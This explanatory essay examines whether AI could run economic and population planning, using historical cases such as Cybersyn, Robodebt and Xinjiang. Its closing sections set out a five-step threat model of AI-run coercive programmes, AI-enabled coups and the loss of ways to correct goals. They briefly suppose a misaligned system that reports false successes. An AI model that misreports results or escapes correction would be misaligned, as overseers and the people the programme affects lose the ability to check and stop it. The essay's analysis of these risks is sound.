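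Language models strengthen the optimistic case in a way that sales records do not. Hayek objected to statistics because they lump different situations together, but a language model can read a million complaint letters without first sorting them into categories. A chatbot trained on Scott's book could pass on Mat Isa's remedy for red ants to a farmer in another country, though somebody would still have to look inside the leaves to see whether the black ants had laid their eggs.

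In a famine like China's, satellites and mobile phones could now show within weeks where a harvest had failed. A planner who adjusted the grain quotas in time could save millions of people.

AI systems are weaker on unusual cases. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute explains that training a statistical model to perform well on average means accepting worse performance in rare situations, so small groups can fare badly. The model may give no sign that it is unreliable in a given case. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people still have an advantage in unusual cases but expect it to shrink as AI systems improve.

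AI could also reduce the supply of knowledge that it draws on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who learn about their own circumstances and the world in general at the same time. Each person's learning adds to what everyone knows, according to the Stone Center's summary, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026). In the model, people stop making the effort to learn if an AI system gives them good enough personal advice, and general knowledge can eventually vanish. Moderately accurate advice can therefore leave people better off than very accurate advice. This result is theoretical, and its strength depends on how readily people stop learning. Farmers who follow an app, for example, might still experiment when its advice fails.

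### Would people tell the planner the truth?

Knowledge reaches a planner only if the people who have it want to share it. Shalizi notes that statistical methods can cope with random errors in the data, but that there is no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie about what they have and what they can produce. Even Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, who support planning, write that a planned economy needs incentives that make it "in people's interest to supply accurate information" (quoted in P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism*).

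AI helps when a planner can check a claim independently. Satellite pictures of fields would have exposed many of the exaggerated harvests of the Great Leap Forward. AI helps much less when the planner has to rely on what people say about themselves. A woman who fears losing her job may tell any official, or any chatbot that reports to one, that she agreed to be sterilized. More data won't help if leaders punish people who bring bad news, as Mao punished Peng Dehuai.

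So AI helps most with the computing problem, considerably with the knowledge problem, and only a little with the incentive problem. Long before modern AI, attempts to build computer systems for planning in Chile and the Soviet Union ran into all three problems.

### Chile's Cybersyn

Salvador Allende became president of Chile in 1970 and began taking large companies into state ownership. Workers pushed him to go faster, and Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) describes how a strike at the Yarur textile mill in 1971 forced the government to do so. The state soon had far more factories than it knew how to manage, and it asked Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, to design a system for them.

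Beer's design had four parts. Telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone lines, would carry daily figures from factories to Santiago. A program would compare them with expected values and flag anything unusual. The factory would have time to solve the problem itself before the program alerted anyone higher up. An economic simulator would let officials try out policies. They would meet in an operations room with seven futuristic chairs and screens on the walls.

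The team built the telex network, early versions of the software and a prototype of the room, but Medina (2011) writes in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* that Chile never completely implemented the system. Beer wanted factory workers to help model their own production, but the engineers often ignored them and talked to the managers instead.

The network proved most useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike to bring down Allende's government. Officials used the telex machines to find out which factories were short of supplies and which roads were open, and to direct the trucks that were still running. *Networked Information and Industrial Output* estimates how much this helped. The strike cut industrial output by about 9 percent. Using monthly figures for twenty sectors, the paper predicts how much the loss of trucking should have hurt each one. The four sectors the government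 prioritized scored an average of 17 points higher on the output index than predicted.

That is weak evidence for Cybersyn. Four sectors picked at random would differ from the rest by at least this much about one time in ten. The benefit was also concentrated in sectors with state-owned companies, simple supply chains and military help with distribution, any of which could have kept goods moving without the telex network. Jacobin calls the whole project a "masterful branding effort", which seems fair about the operations room but too harsh about the network. People helped during the strike by sending each other messages over it, and the planning software contributed little.

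On 11 September 1973 the armed forces attacked the presidential palace, and Allende died that afternoon. Medina writes in *Project Cybersyn* that the coup ended Chile's experiments with both socialism and cybernetic management. Cybersyn had lasted about two years, too short a time to show whether it could have managed an economy in peacetime.

### The Soviet OGAS

Starting in 1962, Viktor Glushkov, a computer scientist in Kyiv, proposed a far larger system, a national network later known as OGAS. It would have a main computer centre in Moscow, about 200 regional centres and as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Planners would see what the economy was producing almost as it happened. Glushkov also hoped to replace cash with electronic payments, but the leadership rejected that idea early on.

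The Politburo considered the plan in October 1970. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it, apparently because it would have given a rival agency more power. The Politburo approved a much smaller programme in which ministries and factories built their own computer systems, many of which could not exchange data. Glushkov kept campaigning until he died in 1982, but nobody built the national network.

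The historian Benjamin Peters blames the failure of OGAS more on competition between Soviet institutions than on Soviet technology. Each ministry gained from controlling its own information, and a manager whose true capacity became visible could expect a higher target the next year. These incentives stopped OGAS before it could address the knowledge problem it was meant to solve.

### When people react to the model

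Even if a ministry overcomes all these obstacles and has an accurate model of how people behave, using the model can make it inaccurate. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their plans when the rules change, a point now known as the *Lucas critique*. A model fitted to years when Russia paid a small, permanent baby bonus would probably mislead a ministry about a large bonus that expires in December, because couples would hurry to have a child before the deadline.

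A prediction can have this effect even without a new policy. Suppose 120 people would normally visit a clinic each Monday. The health ministry starts publishing a forecast of attendance, and for every two people in the forecast, one person stays away to avoid the crowd. The number who come is 120 − 0.5 × forecast. Each week the ministry sets its forecast to the previous Monday's attendance.

| Week | Forecast | People who come |
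|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 90 |
| 3 | 90 | 75 |
| 4 | 75 | 82.5 |

The forecasts approach 80, the only forecast that proves correct. If people reacted twice as strongly, the clinic would be empty one week and full the next, and more data of the same kind would not help. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this effect of forecasts on behaviour *performative prediction* in 2020. They proved that a model repeatedly retrained on the behaviour it has caused will settle down if people's reactions are weak enough and some technical conditions hold.

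A stable forecast can still do harm. When the ministry correctly predicts 80 visitors, it doesn't know whether the 40 people who stayed at home needed a doctor.

### Learning tax policy in a simulation

One way to deal with such reactions is to let simulated people adapt while the planner learns. Researchers at Salesforce did this in 2020 with the AI Economist. In the main version, four simulated workers with different skills collected wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. An AI planner set tax rates for seven income brackets and divided the revenue equally among the workers. The workers learned to pursue their own interests, while the planner learned to maximize productivity multiplied by equality. By that measure, productivity of 90 with an equality score of 0.6 (a product of 54) is better than productivity of 100 with a score of 0.5 (a product of 50).

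The planner's taxes scored 16 percent higher on balancing equality and productivity than a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, even though the simulated workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high-income and low-income years. But when the researchers tested the approach on real people in a simplified version of the game, it did about as well as Saez's formula. The advantage in the simulation had depended on how the simulated workers behaved.

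In the 2022 study "Democratic AI", DeepMind researchers let people judge an AI system's rule for sharing money. Groups of four played an online investment game. One player started each round with 10 coins, and the others often had fewer, sometimes only 2. Players chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent, and a rule then divided the fund among them. The researchers trained the AI system with simulated players, which imitated real players' choices, to find the rule that would win the most votes.

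The rule it found rewarded people for the share of their coins they contributed, so a poor player who gave 2 coins out of 2 did better than a rich player who gave 2 out of 10. Anyone who gave less than about half got almost nothing back. In new games with real people, a majority voted for this rule over an equal split and over a rule that returned each player's own contribution with its growth.

Here the planner's objective came from the people affected, who had tried both rules before they voted. This improves on a target set by a ministry. But the stakes were small, and everyone understood the whole game after a few rounds. The researchers also warned that a system trained to win votes could serve a majority at the expense of a minority, a serious concern for a minority like India's Muslims in 1976.

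### Testing policies on simulated people

Language models have made it possible to simulate people with jobs, opinions and life stories. In 2025, Seth Karten and colleagues at Princeton built the LLM Economist, a simulation of up to 100 workers with backgrounds based on US census data. A language model playing the government proposed tax rates and revised them in light of how the workers responded. By the simulation's measure, the resulting taxes produced more welfare than Saez's formula. But the workers were also language models, so the result is weak evidence about real taxpayers unless they behave like the simulated ones.

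In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues got encouraging results using a language model to simulate individual people. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave the model each transcript, and had it answer survey questions as that person. Its answers matched the person's own about 69 percent of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 81 percent of the time, so the model was about 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves at reproducing their answers.

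A team that included Olivier Toubia of Columbia University ran a larger test in 2025, with weaker results. It built "digital twins" of real people from their answers to hundreds of questions, then compared the twins with those people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person and their twin was about 0.2. A correlation of that size accounts for only 4 percent of the variation between people. The twins also varied less than the people did.

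These results fit together if language models are good at answering familiar survey questions but poor at predicting what a particular person will do in a new situation, which is mostly what a planner needs. Too little variation among simulated people is also dangerous, because the simulation may leave out the few who would react very badly to a policy. And a planner who tests thousands of policies on simulated people will tend to choose ones that score well because of the simulation's mistakes, just as a chatbot can be over-optimized against a reward model. Simulations are therefore safer for finding problems with a policy than for choosing the best one.

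### High-tech modernism

Scott complained that states made people uniform in order to govern them, but algorithms can do almost the reverse. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) point out that bureaucracies put people into a few broad categories, while machine learning sorts them into many narrow ones that keep changing. Netflix, for instance, divides its viewers into more than 2,000 "microcommunities". This kind of sorting, which Farrell and Fourcade call *high-tech modernism*, discards less information than a land register or a census form did, and it can adapt when people change.

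Their main worry is about people's ability to object to how they are classified. Someone who knows which category an official has put them in can object to it, and so can everyone else in the category. Until the 1970s, American lenders openly used sex, marital status and neighbourhood to decide who could borrow. Anyone could see from a map that banks were refusing loans in Black districts. After laws banned such discrimination, lenders turned to individual credit scores, and some now use signals as obscure as how much charge a person keeps in their phone. Racial gaps remain, but an applicant who gets a low score does not know who else has been treated the same way.

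Fine sorting answers part of Scott's complaint. Tanzania's planners might not have put so many villages on semi-arid land if they had had soil data for every field. They could also have used the same data to find out which families had gone back to their old homes. A birth ministry with detailed records could offer each couple the help they need, or work out which couples would give in to pressure most easily. Either way, it would make fewer crude mistakes.

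Those crude mistakes had the political advantage of being visible to everybody. Voters in Haryana knew what had happened in Uttawar and voted out the party responsible. If each household had received a different mixture of payments, threats and messages, voters would have found it harder to recognize a common grievance. *Seeing Like a Data Structure* adds that automated systems may produce a picture of society that even the officials in charge cannot understand.

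Farrell and Fourcade draw mostly on companies that sell advertising, goods or loans. The older categories were often worse for the people in them. For example, a reliable borrower in a district that banks once refused to serve may now get a loan. Software is also easier to test than a bureaucracy in one respect, because an auditor can run the same program on thousands of invented applicants, changing one detail at a time. But the auditor needs access to the program, and a ministry that doesn't want to know the results can refuse it.

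## What have algorithms done in health, welfare and birth policy so far?

Hospitals, welfare agencies and governments that want more births already use software to choose whom to help, investigate or introduce to each other. Most of it is far simpler than a chatbot. One of the most harmful systems mainly divided a person's annual income by 26 to get a fortnightly average. These systems caused harm when their objectives left something out, their data did not fit the decision, their use broke the law or the law itself was too harsh, or people had no effective way to appeal.

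### A hospital score that predicted cost

Many American hospitals give their sickest patients extra nursing and appointments, and use commercial software to choose who gets them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues examined one widely used product at a large teaching hospital. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the next year, and the hospital automatically selected the patients whose predicted costs were in the top 3 percent.

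The researchers compared the scores with the medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients. At the cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The software did not use race and predicted costs well for both groups. But Black patients had worse access to care, so their care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of illnesses. Removing this health gap at the cut-off would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

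The researchers then trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each model predicted.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3 percent |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, so the main fault was in the objective. The manufacturer found the same problem in its own records of 3.7 million patients. It worked with the researchers to try a score that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which removed 84 percent of the gap in illness between Black and White patients with the same score.

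New York's regulators wrote to the product's owner soon after the study came out. A federal rule issued in 2024 gave hospitals until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools. The rule does not require hospitals to publish their findings, so it is hard to know how many have changed what their software predicts.

### Britain's liver transplant score

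Until 2018, the UK offered donated livers to transplant centres by region, and the centres gave them to patients according to need. Most livers from brain-dead donors now go through a national scheme. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the scheme should yield more years of life from the donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

When a liver becomes available, NHS Blood and Transplant uses a statistical formula with 28 inputs to predict how long each suitable patient would live with it and how long without a transplant. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. But the formula counts survival only over the next five years, because its developers lacked good data on longer periods.

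| | Years without a transplant | Years with one | Full gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patient | 3 | 30 | 27 | 2 |
| Older patient | 1 | 10 | 9 | 4 |

The liver would add three times as many years to the younger patient's life, but the older patient gets it.

Researchers found the same pattern when they applied the formula to patients from Edinburgh's transplant unit. It predicted that patients aged 60 or over would typically live 263 days without a transplant, compared with 861 days for patients aged 25 to 49. With a transplant, both groups would live about 1,600 of the 1,826 days the formula counts. The older patients' median score was 1,317 and the younger patients' was 706, although the two groups were equally ill by standard measures.

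As Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, predicted survival with a transplant is similar for most groups, so the algorithm's score mostly measures how soon someone will die without one. This helps prevent deaths on the waiting list, but it doesn't serve the aim of gaining the most years of life. TechInformed, citing a BBC report, says younger people were waiting an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60.

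A patient group had warned about the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The Financial Times later reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, discovered by accident that a score would decide her place in the queue. Her doctors knew little about how it worked and could not override it, and she could not appeal.

The formula also wrongly predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. Patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. The developers had built separate models for the two groups from different sources of data, which probably made the mistake harder to notice. They updated the formula in October 2022.

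The scheme may still have saved lives. Allen, Taylor and colleagues found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years and that survival after a transplant did not get worse. They compared results before and after the scheme began, but it introduced national sharing at the same time as the score, so the score may not have caused the improvement. The longer record is less impressive. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 10 to 11 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list before the scheme. Under the scheme, the figure has varied between 6 and 12 percent.

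The main faults were the time horizon built into the objective and the lack of an appeal. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups asked the health service to give more weight to years of life gained after the first five. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a draft official review that September recommended an immediate appeals process and a score based on need that does not use unadjusted age. The charity also complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect.

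### Breast screening in Sweden

There is much better evidence from Sweden for software that helps radiologists screen women for breast cancer. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In a trial called MASAI, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to this method or to screening with AI. The software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores.

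Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group. False alarms were almost equally common, and radiologists had 44 percent fewer readings to do in the AI group. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. The researchers therefore also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often dangerous ones that screening missed. In 2026 they reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the software missed many more dangerous cancers than a second radiologist would have. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

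The software's target was close to what patients wanted, and doctors could check the images it flagged with further tests. A radiologist still read every image, so no woman would miss a diagnosis because of a low score alone.

### How Robodebt created false debts

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used an automated system known as Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments that it believed it had overpaid. It worked in four steps:

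1. The welfare department compared the income each person had reported while on benefits with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office.
2. If the figures differed, the department asked the person to explain the difference online.
3. If the person did not reply or could not explain it, the software spread the income from the tax records evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year.
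4. It recalculated the benefit for each fortnight as if the person had really earned that average, and demanded the difference back.

The third step was wrong because the law based benefits on what people earned each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then stops working to study. She claims A$500 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income. The software spreads her A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, giving an income of A$1,000 in each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, that income would reduce her benefit to zero, so the department asks her to repay A$6,500 that she doesn't owe.

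Deanna Amato, whose court case led the government to admit in 2019 that the method was unlawful, had worked and studied in this pattern. Her situation was common. In an article for Austaxpolicy, Peter Whiteford, who analysed benefit records for the official inquiry, reports that fewer than 3 percent of young recipients with earnings had a stable income throughout the year, compared with about 5 percent of those on the main unemployment payment. Among people whose income varied, more than 80 percent had times when it differed from their average by more than A$200 a fortnight.

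The department made people disprove debts it had not investigated. Payslips were often hard to find because the first round of checks went back to 2010. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports that the inquiry concluded some people had undoubtedly paid money they did not owe because they could not disprove the debts.

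The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to AAP. Some victims killed themselves.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in 2023 that the department's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. Government lawyers had questioned its legality in 2014, before the scheme began. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard people's appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge these decisions in a higher court, where a ruling might have set a precedent, and it kept using the method on everyone else for more than two years.

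Robodebt therefore had all these faults. Its objective was to save money, it used annual data to make fortnightly decisions, officials broke the law, and successful appeals helped only the people who made them. More advanced software would have made little difference, because a competent clerk could have seen the mistake in Amato's file.

The government refunded or cancelled the debts, then paid about A$112 million in compensation in 2022. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who choose a fixed sum should get it between October 2026 and March 2027, while payments based on individual losses will start in mid-2028. About 125,000 claimants have registered, according to SBS.

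Under the split proposed in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), a company that funded the case would receive A$71 million, leaving claimants an average of about A$3,200 each. Close relatives and partners can also claim for psychiatric illness if a false debt contributed to a death.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to decide which childcare benefit applications to check. Amnesty International found in 2021 that not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand but did not know why they had scored high.

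The worst harm came afterwards, when parents who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs often had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019, so appealing rarely helped. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

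The use of nationality was a fault in the data, but the harsh law and the courts' acceptance of it did more damage. Many of the accusations came from fraud teams that investigated whole childcare agencies at a time, so it is unclear how many families the model itself harmed.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about the childcare scandal when it built Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and make fewer mistakes. It later gave journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw unusual access to the project, and they published their findings in 2025.

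The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. They chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect, and used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not nationality, gender or age. In tests, the model still wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens. The developers largely removed this gap by giving some past cases more weight in training.

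In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often than others. It also recommended more investigations than caseworkers did, without being better at finding problems. The city ended the project that November.

The fault was mainly in the data. A few thousand investigations were too few to ensure that a correction made in testing would hold for new applicants, and they covered only people officials had already chosen to investigate. A council that represents welfare recipients made the more basic objection that the model was designed to find reasons to distrust applicants rather than ways to help them. The city went ahead with the pilot anyway, but it had decided in advance what to measure and was willing to stop, so the failure affected far fewer people than Robodebt did.

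Software can also help a government find people to pay. During the pandemic, Togo used satellite images and patterns of mobile phone use to choose which poor people would get emergency cash. Emily Aiken and colleagues reported in 2022 that this method missed 4 to 21 percent fewer of the poorest people than choosing by area or occupation would have. It missed more of them than a full household register would have, but Togo had no such register. People without phones were the most likely to be missed.

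### Predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta

In 2018 Juan Manuel Urtubey, governor of the Argentine province of Salta, said on television that software could identify, five or six years in advance, the girls who were 86 percent "predestined" to become pregnant as teenagers. The province had developed the system with Microsoft, using data on about 12,000 girls and young women from poor districts, including their ethnicity, disabilities and whether their homes had hot water.

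Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires examined the published method and found three serious problems:

- **The test was too easy.** The data used to test the model contained near-identical copies of records used to train it, so the model could score well by recognizing a girl it had already seen.
- **The answers were unreliable.** Many families would not tell a government interviewer about a teenager's pregnancy, and some would be more willing than others.
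- **The data could not support the forecast.** The survey recorded a girl's circumstances and whether she had already been pregnant at about the same time. To predict a pregnancy five years ahead, the developers needed to follow girls for five years.

The 86 percent figure is therefore meaningless as a forecast. The objective was also poor, because even a correct prediction would not show what would help a girl. The girls had little chance to object to the label. A 2022 WIRED investigation found no official assessment of what had happened to them.

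Argentina's teenage birth rate fell by almost half between 2018 and 2021. The software cannot explain a nationwide fall. A national programme that offered advice and contraceptive implants in Salta and several other provinces is a more likely cause of at least part of it. That programme did not depend on predicting which girls would become pregnant.

### Tokyo's matchmaking app

Tokyo's government runs a dating service, Tokyo Enmusubi, which uses AI to suggest partners based on users' answers about their values and what they want. Users must prove they are single and confirm their income. The service opened to the public in September 2024. In 2025, births in Tokyo rose for the first time in a decade, and *Tokyo reverses baby bust with AI matchmaking and generous subsidies* (Sim, 2026) links the rise to the service.

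| Tokyo | Number | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Births in 2025 | 85,064 | +857 |
| Marriages in 2025 | 79,481 | +3,040 |
| Births in the first half of 2026 | not given | +2,278 |

At most, the app caused a tiny share of the rise in births in 2025. A couple who met on its opening day would have had to conceive within about six months to have a baby that year, and few Japanese couples have children before they marry. The app could have affected births in 2026 more. But to account for even a tenth of the extra marriages in 2025, it would have had to produce about 300 that would not have happened otherwise.

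The marriage trend is a better explanation. Marriages in Tokyo also rose in 2024, and some couples had probably put off their weddings during the pandemic. Tokyo's subsidies, including those for childcare, childbirth and egg freezing, may have helped too, and some of them began before the app. Births in the rest of Japan rose by only about 510 in the first half of 2026, which suggests that something particular to Tokyo contributed. That could be the subsidies or the young people who keep moving there, since more young residents can raise the number of births even if each woman has no more children than before.

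Superstition might have affected the timing. 2026 is a Year of the Fire Horse, traditionally considered unlucky for girls, and Japanese births fell by about a quarter in the last one, 1966. Some couples may have hurried to have a baby in 2025, but the further rise in 2026 makes this unlikely to be the main cause.

So far, the problem is how people have interpreted the birth figures, not the service itself. Using the app is voluntary, and a bad match means an unpleasant evening. The city could measure the app's effect by offering places by lottery and comparing marriage rates between people who got a place and those who did not.

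### Surveillance and birth control in Xinjiang

There is strong evidence of both computerized surveillance and coercive birth control in Xinjiang, the western Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, but much less evidence of how far the surveillance contributed to the coercive birth control.

In 2019 Human Rights Watch analysed an app that officials in Xinjiang used with a police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The platform combined information from checkpoints, phones, home visits and other sources, and flagged people for investigation. A leaked spreadsheet from the region's Karakax county records officials' reasons for holding people in internment camps. The Associated Press reported in 2020 that the most common reason was having too many children, which accounted for 149 of the 484 detainees listed.

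Some entries in the spreadsheet mention alerts from the platform, but the spreadsheet does not show that software discovered the extra children. Officials could have learned about them from household registers or home visits, much as birth planning workers tracked women's pregnancies without computers in the 1970s.

The evidence about births comes mainly from official statistics and interviews. Xinjiang's birth rate fell from 15.9 per 1,000 people in 2017 to 8.1 in 2019. The UN human rights office noted in its August 2022 assessment that doctors in Xinjiang performed 243 sterilizations per 100,000 people in 2018, compared with 32 in China as a whole. Women told the office about forced IUD insertions and possible forced sterilizations. The office found "credible indications" that the authorities had violated reproductive rights by coercively enforcing birth limits since 2017.

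China rejected the assessment as disinformation. It says its surveillance fights terrorism and crime, and that it applies birth limits lawfully and equally to every ethnic group. It attributes the fall in births to these limits, economic development, later marriage and the decline of religious extremism. In 2017 the region ended a rule that had allowed minorities to have more children than Han Chinese, which probably explains some of the fall. But development and later marriage usually change birth rates slowly, so they are unlikely to explain a drop of nearly half in two years, and they do not explain so many sterilizations.

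Coercion therefore probably reduced births in Xinjiang, but nobody has shown how many births the software helped to prevent. The main faults were the objective and the lack of an independent court where people could challenge their detention. More accurate data would not have protected a couple who had more children than the rules allowed.

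## Would a far more capable AI avoid these failures or enlarge them?

Most health and welfare software today handles one kind of decision at a time, such as which debt to raise or which patient to call. A far more capable AI could run a whole programme, choosing the measures, writing the messages and changing the plan when results are poor. Some people fear this would end in catastrophe. Their argument has five steps, and a government that wants more births can serve as the example.

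1. **The government delegates the goal.** It gives an AI system a target, such as 2.1 births per woman, and the authority to change payments and rules.
2. **The system measures people more closely.** It combines medical, tax and phone records to predict who might have a child and what would influence them.
3. **The system secures compliance.** It tailors messages to each couple and automatically cuts the benefits of those who hold out.
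4. **The government stops needing officials who might refuse.** Software takes over from clerks, inspectors and eventually police.
5. **The goal becomes hard to revise.** Outsiders cannot tell what the system is doing, and people who object have no way to stop it.

### How much of this has happened before?

Governments have delegated numerical goals before. India's health ministry gave the states sterilization targets, and Russia now grades its governors on fertility. But the people who received those targets could delay acting on them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect competition between states to push governments towards AI administrators. AI administrators would also work without rest and, if the controls on them held, take no bribes and build no power base of their own. Governments will therefore plausibly use AI widely. The idea that leaders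 would also let it set the rules is conjecture, since rulers like Ceaușescu wanted more control for themselves.

Closer measurement has the most historical support. Chinese birth planning workers kept records of women's periods, Romanian doctors examined women at work, and Xinjiang's police platform already combines data from phones and checkpoints. The Chinese and Romanian checks needed large staffs, and computers make such work cheaper. It is less clear how well a system could then predict what a couple will do. Researchers' "digital twins" of real people matched them only weakly in new situations.

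Robodebt showed that automated penalties can reach hundreds of thousands of people before anyone stops them. It is less certain that an AI could persuade people to have more children. Spain's baby bonus raised births only slightly, so a chatbot would have to influence couples far more than the bonus did to bring Spain near replacement level. Even if it didn't raise births at all, AI persuasion could still do harm by convincing people that they had no reason to complain.

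The evidence on officials who refuse is mixed. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly decided that a computer's warning of American missiles was a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more generally that the world needed human control to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether military AI could allow this kind of disobedience. In India, a doctor at Uttawar refused to sterilize a man with one child but gave in when the police insisted, and the campaign found enough doctors and teachers to carry out 8 million operations. An AI system trained to refuse unlawful orders might resist pressure better than a teacher about to lose her salary.

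But whoever controls the training decides what the system refuses, and can change every copy at once. Sanjay Gandhi lacked that power, and his influence faded with distance from New Delhi, which spared Kerala much of what Haryana suffered. If a single AI system had run the sterilization campaign, distance might not have protected anyone.

The most conjectural step is the claim that the failures would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals and rules, and says the danger to civilization is losing those ways permanently. China's one-child policy came closest to such a loss. It lasted 35 years, partly because the commission that measured its results needed the policy to continue. It still ended, as did every other coercive birth programme described here except the one in Xinjiang, whose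 present state is hard to establish from outside.

A chain of steps is less likely than any one of them. If each of five steps had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a 33 percent chance. At 50 percent per step, it would have a 3 percent chance. People who disagree moderately about each step can therefore disagree enormously about the outcome. But a programme can do terrible harm without completing the chain, as India's campaign did when human officials used targets, pressure and force.

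### Three ways an AI-run programme could go wrong

People worried about AI and population policy often have different dangers in mind. An AI system is *aligned* if it does what the people in charge of it want, and *misaligned* if it pursues something else.

| Danger | What goes wrong | A similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | The system pursues something its operators did not ask for | Indian recruiters who recorded men over 50 as younger to meet their targets |
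| Faithful AI with a bad objective | The system does what its operators asked, but they asked for the wrong thing | Hospital software that predicted cost when the hospital wanted to find the sickest patients |
| AI in the hands of a coercive government | The operators want the coercion | Romania's abortion decree |

Alignment research mainly addresses the misaligned system. It would not have helped the hospital, whose software predicted costs accurately. And it could make a coercive government more dangerous, because a perfectly obedient system would carry out orders that some doctors and soldiers would refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns of this. The main risk factors it lists include an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders, and it describes such coups as possible even in established democracies.

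The dangers can also combine. A government might hand a harsh but limited birth policy to a system that reports false successes, and then nobody would know how many people the policy had hurt.

### How earlier programmes ended

Several coercive or unlawful programmes ended only because someone outside the administration could stop them, or because the rulers began to see that the programmes were harming their own interests.

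| Programme | How long it lasted | What ended it | What this required |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's sterilization campaign | About 10 months | An election | A leader who held a vote and accepted the result |
| Romania's abortion decree | 23 years | A revolution | Soldiers who stopped obeying |
| China's one-child policy | 35 years | The ruling party reversed it | Leaders who saw that it was hurting the country's economy |
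| Robodebt | 4 years | A court case | A government that obeyed the law once it faced a judge |

An election can remove a government whether people or machines carry out its policies, but better forecasts help voters only if the leader has to face an election. Indira Gandhi did not have to call the 1977 election when she did, and apparently expected to win it. With a good forecasting system, she might have learned that sterilizations were turning northern voters against her, and could have stopped them earlier. But she might also have learned that she would lose, and could have postponed the vote again.

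A revolution depends much more on human soldiers. In December 1989, Romanian forces fired on protesters in the city of Timișoara, but within a week the army had changed sides and Ceaușescu had fled. Machines would not change sides out of sympathy. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government. Revolution therefore looks like the least likely of these endings to remain possible if AI did the policing as well as the administration.

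*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because borders no longer keep AI out and machines cannot feel the loyalty, honour and spirit of sacrifice on which strong states rely. But a dictator needs loyal soldiers because disloyal ones may disobey, and a machine can obey without being loyal. The argument is stronger if outsiders might seize the system, because a rival or foreign government that controlled it could turn the whole police force on the dictator overnight.

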